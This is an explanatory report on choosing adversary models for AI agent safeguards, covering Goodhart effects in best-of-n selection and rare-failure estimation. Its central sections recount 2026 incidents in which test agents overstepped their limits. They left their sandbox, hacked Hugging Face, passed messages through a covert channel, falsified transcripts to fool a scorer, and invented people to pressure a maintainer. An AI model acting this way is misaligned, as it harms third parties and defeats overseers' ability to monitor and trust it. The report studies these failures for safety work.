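The reason is how strongly a threshold favours valuable drafts. A draft of value v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, a draft worth 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as a draft worth 0. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the draft worth 2 is only (10/8)³, or 1.95, times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, the factor is 1.06. Almost every draft that passes does so because of one huge error, and valuable drafts are hardly more likely to have such an error than worthless ones.

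The table shows the average value of the selected drafts when value is standard normal and the error is either standard normal or the heavy-tailed one just described.

| Drafts selected by score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, a developer does best by choosing from a small batch, and searching through a million drafts gains almost nothing. The developer could not have predicted this from the size of typical errors, because the heavy-tailed error in this example has a variance of 0.75, less than the normal error's variance of 1.

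Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected value of what passes the threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises, provided that value has no upper limit and the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, in the sense that Pr[X > t + 1]/Pr[X > t] goes to zero. Under these conditions, a larger search keeps increasing the expected value, though slowly.

A limit on KL divergence also fails when the score is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues showed that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. In the example above, a search could give 1% of its probability to drafts that score over 1,000, which the model produces about once in a billion. That adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.15. If the search instead gives one part in 100,000 to drafts that score over a million, the average score still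 rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The average value hardly changes in either case. Limiting the factor by which any draft's probability can rise, as a quantilizer does, rules out both searches. Capping the score does too, since a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal-looking scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. They then used the reward model's gradients to search for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. So the search did not find the enormous errors at low divergence that the theorem requires.

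This is mildly reassuring about learned reward models of that kind, but a test suite is a different kind of scorer. If a program empties a directory and so passes every remaining test, that is one large error, and nothing guarantees that such errors quickly become rarer as they get larger.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be violated in practice, and it surely is for the coding agent, because a program that passes by exploiting the tests is less likely to do the job properly. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" can also mislead. In the theorem, the worst outcome is the average value of an unselected draft, so the search is useless but harmless. A deletion is much worse than that. Search makes deletions common only if large errors and harm go together, as they do when clearing the directory makes the tests pass.

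### Whether an agent presses on its own safeguards

So far, the search has run into errors because they happen to score well. Researchers disagree about whether a capable planning agent also seeks out weak points in its safeguards, including its own values.

The argument starts with a planner in which one part proposes plans and another, a value function or "grader", scores them. Any plan the grader badly overrates will rank near the top, so a planner that searches for the highest-rated plan is in effect searching for the grader's mistakes. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, accept this argument for an agent that considers every possible plan and takes the highest-rated one, or whose only aim is a high rating. They use it to argue against building such agents.

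In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant notes that any optimization, not only adversarial optimization, can drastically change the importance of small probabilities and small errors. In one of his examples, a search looks through random numbers between 0 and 1 for the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With 10,000, it is almost certainly near 1, because any number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than 0 is, and the chance that none of them is that high is about two in a billion. If the search uses 0.501 instead of 0.499, the winner is almost certainly near 0. An error of 0.002 in the objective therefore makes almost no difference to a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one.

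The forum essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* makes a third argument, about learning. It argues that a safety assumption is either true or false, so nobody can force it like a lock. But if the assumption is false, a good enough learner may discover that, or something that follows from it, and then the developer would rather have a worse learner. The essay treats this wish as the mark of an adversarial situation, even when nobody is hostile. Its example is an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults. Some groups became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their eggs and larvae. This happened without anything working against Wade, because there were many ways for a group to have few adults.

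The essay's criterion is useful but too broad. It identifies cases in which more capability makes things worse, and some of those are purely extremal. For example, a developer facing heavy-tailed errors would also prefer a weaker search, and the table above involves no second party. A commenter on the essay objected that a false assumption can do damage whether or not the system discovers it, as in a badly designed reactor, and that a capable system might notice that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it. The essay's author replied that the assumptions in question are about the learner itself, such as the belief that training a system to predict text will not also teach it long-term planning.

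Those who doubt that an agent would work against its own safeguards argue that it could reflect on how it plans. In the discussion below Turner and Baker's post, one commenter observed that a simple planner predicts the results of carrying out a given plan, but not the results of using a given method to find plans. An agent that predicted both would recognize that rating every possible plan is likely to make it choose one it has overrated, and would drop the method to get better results. Turner added that people usually consider only a handful of plans, at most three in his own case, and that habits and a sense of what is plausible rule out most others before any rating begins. Another commenter expected a similar contrast in language models. Asked for an essay praising a company, a model that samples its text would mostly write something reasonable, whereas a search for the top-scoring text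 might return the word "good" 600 times.

Other participants were not persuaded. One doubted that anyone could leave out planning if it proves effective for building capable AI, and thought researchers would have to make it safe. Turner replied that he objected to particular designs, not to planning itself. Another pointed out that an agent that rules out some plans still looks for the best of the rest, and may choose a bad one. People fall for cults and strange ideologies even though they reflect, and an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner answered that people who profit from deceiving us design much of what fools us. He granted that humans sometimes fall for adversarial inputs, and said he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had before, because of the argument from religions. But he saw a large difference in degree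 between an agent that runs some risk of fooling itself and one that tries to.

Much of this disagreement depends on whose standards define an error. A reflective agent has good reason to avoid plans that would fool it by its own standards, but that gives it no reason to avoid plans that are bad only by its designer's standards. If the coding agent cares about working software, a test that passes because a directory is empty has fooled it, and it may well notice. If it cares about passing tests, the same program is a success, and reflection won't change that judgment. The reflective argument therefore gives reason to expect a safeguard to hold only to the extent that the agent already shares its purpose.

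Quintin Pope raised a separate objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argued that security thinking suits an opponent that can reason about how to get around defenses, and the laws that govern how training shapes a model cannot. A misaligned AI system could, but the research problem is to avoid making one. Pope sees great progress on that problem, mostly because models trained on large amounts of text learn how people would want an incomplete instruction filled in. The usual reply is that training, though neutral, is still a search through possible models for one that scores well on the chosen data, so a poorly chosen score can select a model that acts as an opponent. The remaining disagreement is about how easily training produces such a model.

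Whether a failure is extremal or adversarial Goodhart matters less for choosing an adversary model than the intensity of the debate suggests. The search that found a streaming sketch's secret signs broke the sketch without modeling an opponent.

The coding agent also combines the two kinds of planner in the dispute. Turner later clarified that "grader optimization" means that the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is doing this, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. The model that writes the drafts may resemble the second person, but the loop around it resembles the first because it selects a draft by test score alone. A careful model lowers the base rate of harmful drafts, but the loop can still multiply that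 rate by up to the number of drafts, and the model cannot reflect on the final choice if it never sees it.

### Three questions about a particular failure

A developer can classify a particular agent without settling the general dispute, mostly by answering three questions, each of which can be tested.

The developer can test whether the failure raises the score by running the agent in a copy of its environment and comparing the draft the loop selects from each batch with another picked at random from the same batch. If the loop's selections fail more often, selection favours the failure. Deletions that occur once in a million drafts are too rare for this test, so the developer will need a more common stand-in, such as any change outside the project folder. If the agent may submit only what a scanner has approved, approval counts as part of the score.

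In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, an agent's knowledge of the safeguard distinguishes adversarial misalignment from a search that merely stumbles on an extreme case. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* treats situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, as a route to exploitation separate from a direct incentive. The signs are notes or reasoning that mention the scanner, attempts to open its files, and drafts that change when the task description says the scanner is switched off. Limiting the search may help less against an agent that knows where the scanner is weak, because it may need only one draft.

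A developer can test whether the agent responds to the safeguard by replacing the scanner, unannounced, with one that has different blind spots. If the same kinds of failure continue, whether or not the new scanner catches them, the agent's search did not depend on the scanner. If the failures move to the new blind spots after some rejections, the agent is learning from the verdicts. If they move there before the agent has received any verdicts, it must be getting information about the scanner in some other way.

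| Question | Answer | Adversary model it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure raise the score? | No | Oblivious, with the base rate as the estimate |
| | Yes | Oblivious, with the selection bound, if the agent writes all its drafts before any feedback; otherwise black-box adaptive |
| Does the agent model the safeguard? | No | No stronger than the agent's feedback requires |
| | Yes | Black-box adaptive if it knows only the safeguard's behaviour; white-box if it can read the code or weights |
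| Does it respond when the safeguard changes? | No | Oblivious |
| | Only after feedback | Black-box adaptive |
| | Before any feedback | White-box |

When the answers point to different adversary models, the developer should choose the strongest of them. For example, an agent may keep detailed notes on a scanner even though getting past it gains nothing on the current task, and the next task may reward that knowledge. In the reverse case, which is probably more common, the failure raises the score and shifts when the scanner changes, but nothing suggests that the agent is aware of a scanner. The loop is then adapting by trial and error. The failure is extremal from the agent's side but adversarial from the designer's, so the black-box adaptive model is the right one.

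A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes". A few hundred batches can miss a modest effect of selection, and a failure that doesn't raise the score on one set of tasks may raise it on another. A capable agent might also recognise the replaced scanner as a test and behave differently during it. If the agent can access the scanner's files, the developer should therefore either assume the white-box model, even when all three answers are "no", or remove the access and ask the three questions again.

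## Recorded cases of agents breaking rules to finish a task

The coding agent is an invented case. In July 2026, real agents trying to pass a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators have since read what the agents wrote while they worked, so we can check the standard adversary models against how real agents searched for a way to pass.

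### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each to work alone.

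Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some noticed that they could leave messages for one another through an internal service for installing software packages. Later, they noticed that the service also offered a way onto the internet. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online. By July 13, according to OpenAI, agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

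Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026. It reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until July 20.

The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on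 an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

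Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no legitimate solution. METR cites an ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, but the figures may be compatible because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. A model could therefore have passed a task by another route even if the specified flaw could not be exploited.

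On an impossible task, every plan that passes breaks a rule. An agent that keeps searching until a plan passes will therefore either fail or break a rule, even if few of its first ideas break one. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents rarely gave up and that they turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked. A larger share of agents also used the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

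Training had probably made such plans more common. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the internal model's training runs. A base rate measured before that run would have been too low for the agents tested in July.

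The instructions and software around a model can also greatly affect how often it breaks rules. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran under the set-up that OpenAI uses for its products. Even if that result holds up, and the model was not behaving better because it suspected a test, many runs could still produce some violations. If 5% of runs went out of bounds under the test set-up and 0.05% under the production one, 20,000 production runs would still include about ten violations. Even a few could matter, since in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

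### Answers or the scorer

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to find answers, describing the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". In its August technical report, OpenAI likewise described agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR reached a different conclusion, because within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look at theirs. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, and their attempts to learn how it worked led to the attack on Hugging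 Face.

METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
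| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or transcripts. These figures are rough, because METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and it did not check the classifications closely. For its analysis, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The agents also kept going after they had the flags, which is stronger evidence for METR's explanation.

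OpenAI now largely accepts that fact. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day as METR's report, still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. But it adds that most agents already had the correct flag, and that reasoning about the grader often led them to continue the attack. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis. The motives also overlap, since a transcript of a legitimate solution could show an agent both how to do the task and what a scorer would accept.

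The difference still matters for an adversary model. If the agents are trying to get answers, the designer can protect the answer key and expect the search to stop once an agent has the flag. Agents trying to get a passing grade may continue after that, and their targets then include the scorer and any records it reads.

The agents were wrong about the scorer because they had read an accurate description of a different grader. OpenAI used its own version, which did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Breaking into Hugging Face did nothing to improve their scores. The first question in the test for extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects is whether an action like this raises the score. A developer would have answered "no" and expected no pressure toward the attack, but the agents believed the answer was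 "yes". A guarantee that depends on an agent's objective therefore has to cover the score as the agent understands it, including mistakes that the designer may not foresee.

### What the agents knew

For the most part, the agents seem to have had no malicious intent. The motives in METR's table don't include a wish to damage Hugging Face.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. In the transcripts METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged that their behavior was unintended, and METR saw none that thought the hacking was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorized attacks only on the target server. Another recognized that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

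At least one agent declined to join after judging that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. This was rare, as over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. A few others limited their own actions. One had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered social engineering, and the agent that had suggested the email complied.

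A model that assumes a worst-case adversary overstates how far these agents were willing to go, because that adversary would have no such scruples. But a designer could hardly have relied on those scruples, since they prevented an email but not a break-in. No agent warned a human, and METR's search of all its transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

The agents also tried to deceive the grader. At least 20% of those in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and METR considers this figure an underestimate. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, and both METR and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers at OpenAI. However, some agents did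 try to mislead Hugging Face's staff by giving malicious code changes harmless-sounding descriptions.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR reported finding the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. If METR is right, deception aimed at a scorer can also mislead a human investigator who reads the same record, whether or not the agent intended that.

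Outside experts disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue" as soon as the incident became public. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that it had not, because it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair description because the behavior was so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as the word did not imply malicious goals. Later evidence supports Hobbhahn's view, since the instructions ruled out other approaches and the agents knew it. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, that knowledge makes the attack misalignment rather than a mistake.

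### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a smaller incident on July 28. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out to reach it. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in total against real people and organisations.

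| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

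Difficulty contributed here too. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In others, the agent went beyond that scope even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. A developer who removed every impossible task would therefore still have to plan for violations. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

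What the agents knew is less clear than in the OpenAI case. AISI is not yet certain when they understood that their actions affected the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which an agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". The agent nevertheless seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If so, it may not have meant to deceive any real person, but the maintainer needed the same protection either way.

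The table's 21% figure for Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how often it goes out of bounds, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, because their 44 runs would rule out only rates above about 7% even if they had been independent.

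Neither incident shows how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Both organisations chose tasks that require hacking and removed safeguards that customers' models have, and OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. METR's percentages also apply to a selected group, because most of its transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The 20% interested in tampering is therefore a share of agents that had already found an unauthorized channel, and the share among all the agents OpenAI launched could be much lower.

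Even if violations are rare, ordinary use could still produce many of them, because it involves far more runs than testing and users may unknowingly set impossible tasks. AISI sees no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing, which is somewhat reassuring, but only to the extent that someone would have noticed it. At OpenAI, for example, agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May. An internal team saw some of this late that month, but incident responders in early July did not grasp its significance.

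### The standard models against the events

The oblivious model does not fit this case, because the agents did not fix their inputs in advance. Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, the share rose above 90% within hours.

OpenAI had also unintentionally run something close to an experiment in which a safeguard is replaced to see whether failures appear elsewhere. On July 5 and 6, it fixed the known weaknesses in the package service and rebuilt the service, which erased an earlier message board. New runs began on the evening of July 7, and about twenty hours later agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. They found it by exploring the rebuilt service, as a black-box adaptive adversary would. The comparison is imperfect because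 the internal model had been trained while agents were using the earlier board and may have learned to look for one.

An agent received no feedback from the scorer while working, and its run ended when it submitted an answer, so on its own it would have learned nothing about the scorer. Agents got around this by using the message board. Some volunteered to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, and METR found that one of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this information to plan their own attempts. A developer who examined one run at a time would have seen no feedback, even though the group was learning from one submission to the next.

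The agents did not begin with white-box access either, but they tried to get it. They read ExploitGym's paper and public code, looked for the scorer's source code, and by July 13 had administrator credentials for the package service. The standard models fix what the adversary can see, but these agents could gain more access as they worked. A description of their access that was correct on July 7 would have been wrong by July 13. It is safer to assume that an agent will have the greatest access it could reach from its starting point, unless there is good reason to think it cannot get there.

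The number of agents also matters more when they pool what they find. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way past some barrier. If they work alone, an average of 1.2 get past it. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds and all 1,200 can follow, so the average rises to about 840. In the incident, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. The agents also divided up the work. A single coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work that traced back to it.

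METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even running for a very long time. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of the effort was wasted and the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by July 13. Even so, a safeguard had to withstand the combined search effort of the whole group.

The usual description of an optimizing agent is least accurate about the agents' goals. Many agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others. Some looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent under this pressure reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." OpenAI described another case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent told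 it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

An adversary model would have ruled out these sacrifices if it had assumed that each agent maximizes its own score, or had treated the agents as rational nodes in the sense of Aiyer and colleagues. The Byzantine class, which allows any behavior, is more realistic for agents that can find a way to communicate, even if each agent started with only the goal of passing a test.

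## Setting the guarantee target and testing whether it is met

The agents in the July 2026 incident gained access as they worked and misjudged what their scorer checked. A developer who chooses an adversary model in advance will sometimes describe the agent wrongly, so it matters how much of the safety argument depends on that description. The guarantee target is the statement the safety argument has to establish. It specifies a failure, the highest probability of that failure the developer will accept, and the party the guarantee has to hold against.

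### How rare a deletion has to be

Suppose a company runs the coding agent on 100,000 tasks a day, still with 1,000 drafts per task, and will accept one deletion outside the project per year, or one per 36.5 million tasks.

At present, one draft in a million deletes something. If a draft's score is independent of whether it deletes anything, the company should expect one deletion every ten days. If deleting drafts always score highest, it should expect about 100 a day. To reach one a year, the company would have to reduce the base rate to about 3 in 100 million in the first case and about 3 in 100 billion in the second.

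The company could also change the search to use ten drafts per task, so that even the second case requires a base rate of only about 3 in a billion. Submitting a random one of the best 100 drafts, as a quantilizer would, has the same effect. Both changes make the submitted programs somewhat worse. A third option is to run the programs under an account that has no permission to write outside the project. If the operating system reliably enforces that rule, the company no longer needs a base rate for this failure.

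### Four possible targets

These options correspond to different kinds of guarantee. In the table, ε is the highest acceptable probability of failure.

| Target | What the developer must show | Cost | What it suits | What makes it invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case rate | Failure has probability at most ε on inputs like those in use | Lowest; about 3/ε clean runs | Accidents | The inputs change, or selection changes which outputs count |
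| Bounded-search guarantee | Failure has probability at most ε after a stated number of drafts and amount of feedback, for a stated objective | An estimate of a much smaller base rate, and limits on drafts, feedback and sharing | Accidents made likelier by selection; misalignment in which the agent accepts harm as a means | Copies pool results, the model changes, or the stated objective is wrong |
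| Worst case, black-box adaptive | No strategy that sees only the safeguard's outputs succeeds with probability above ε | A proof, and often secrets that the safeguard must protect and renew | Misuse by outsiders; misaligned agents that probe the safeguard | The agent learns the safeguard's code, weights or secrets |
| Worst case, white-box | The same, for strategies that also see the code, weights and memory | Highest; may be impossible for a learned safeguard | Misuse by insiders; misaligned agents that can read the safeguard's files | The agent can act in a way the proof left out, or a computational assumption is false |

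The figure of 3/ε comes from the probability of seeing no failures. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn), which falls to 5% when n reaches 3/ε. To show with 95% confidence that deletions happen at most once a year, the company would need about 110 million submissions without a deletion, which is three years of its entire workload. Checking individual drafts takes just as long if the company has to assume that a draft with a deletion is always the one submitted, because it would need about 110 billion drafts without a deletion and the agent writes 100 million a day.

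An average-case rate also depends on which runs the developer counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from runs with little opportunity for such an intrusion. A customer could not learn from either rate how often an agent with internet access and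 a hard task breaks into other systems.

A bounded-search guarantee based on the selection bound holds whatever the agent's objective is. A guarantee that assumes score and failure are independent allows a base rate a thousand times higher, but it no longer holds if the agent is optimizing for something other than that score.

Most learned safeguards, such as a classifier that scans programs, can't meet the worst-case targets, but simple mechanisms have a better chance. An agent that has read every line of the operating system's permission check still can't write to a protected folder unless the check has a bug or the agent can obtain another account. So a white-box guarantee for a small piece of ordinary software may be easier to establish than a black-box guarantee for a large neural network.

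### Whether to assume that the agent is hostile

A developer who assumes an agent is hostile doesn't need to know what it wants, which is an advantage because agents' aims are hard to establish. For example, in AISI's follow-up to its July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent's own account of what it considers harmful is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee.

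Systems engineers argued for setting intent aside before anyone deployed such agents. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed that engineers start with the losses they want to prevent, then work out which constraints the system must enforce. Those constraints should hold whether the threat is an honest mistake or an attack. AISI (2026) took a similar position after its incident, stating that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. For the coding agent, the constraint would be that no submitted program changes files outside its project.

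The case against assuming hostility is that the resulting guarantee may be impossible to prove, or may take so much work that the project ends up with none. The impossibility results for streaming algorithms show that this can happen even for small, well-understood programs. Developers also have less time to fix the weaknesses that ordinary tasks are likely to expose if they must fix ones that no score-seeking agent would look for. Constraining the agent does not avoid this problem, because someone has to think of each constraint and find a way to enforce it. File permissions, for example, cannot stop the agent from submitting a program that corrupts the project's own data.

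Safety arguments from AI developers mix the two approaches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues partly from disposition, rating it very unlikely that severe misalignment pervades a model's behavior unnoticed. It also argues from safeguards, rating catastrophic harm as likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is unknown and pervasive. Anthropic is thus less confident in its safeguards under the assumption closest to a hostile agent, and relies on that assumption probably being false.

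A guarantee based on a weaker adversary model is easier to meet, but it can fail abruptly. Suppose the company achieves a base rate of 3 in 100 billion for programs that delete files and get past the scanner. Across all its tasks, it should expect the agents to write about one such program a year. If the copies work separately, that means at most about one deletion a year. If they share a log of successful programs, they could reuse the first one in thousands of tasks the same day. The guarantee can also fail abruptly if the agent gets the scanner's code, because it can then write programs that it knows will pass, and the base rate for unselected drafts no longer applies to them.

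This argument is harder to settle for agents in general because different harms need different protection. The company can assume a hostile agent where a simple mechanism can enforce the constraint, as with files outside the project, and use a bounded-search guarantee for harms within the agent's permissions. It then relies on its description of the agent's aims only for harms within those permissions, where backups and audits can limit the damage.

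### Estimating rates too small to count

A bounded-search guarantee requires a base rate, and the company can't wait three years to get one by counting failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways to estimate a probability too small to measure by sampling.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, Q, in which the failure is common, and then corrects for the change. If D is the original distribution and F the failure set, then

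Pr[x ∈ F under D] = average over x drawn from Q of (D(x)/Q(x) if x ∈ F, and 0 otherwise).

For the coding agent, Q could be the same model with an added instruction to tidy up the disk. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts written under that instruction delete outside files, and each of the 100 is 10,000 times as likely with the instruction as without it. The estimated probability of such a deletion without the instruction is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. Sampling without the instruction would take about 100 million drafts to produce as many deletions. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the ratio D(x)/Q(x) for each draft.

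The estimate's accuracy depends on how well Q covers the failures. If half of all deletions come from cleanup commands and half from a mistyped path, an instruction to tidy up may produce only the first kind. The estimate would then probably be about half the true rate.

Activation extrapolation estimates how likely a failure is without needing to find one. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal activations, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the failure would occur. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. A flood engineer could do the same by combining every recorded tide with every recorded storm surge. The method goes wrong if the parts are uncorrelated but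 not independent, just as the engineer would underestimate floods if surges tended to arrive at high tide.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

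Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat direct sampling. The method that adjusted each position in the input separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, did better on the larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

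Importance sampling has to find failures before it can weigh them, so it amounts to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its flaws. This is a weakness when the agent itself searches, because the estimate is zero if the tester's search finds nothing, even though a more capable agent might find the failure. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

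Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, added a third method and a different way to score all of them. Their method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones:

Pr[s ≥ τ] = Π_k Pr[s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1}].

Here s measures how close an activation is to producing the target token, τ is the value of s at which it does, and the levels L_k rise towards τ. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them at or above the level. If a tenth of the activations are kept each time, nine levels reach a probability of one in a billion.

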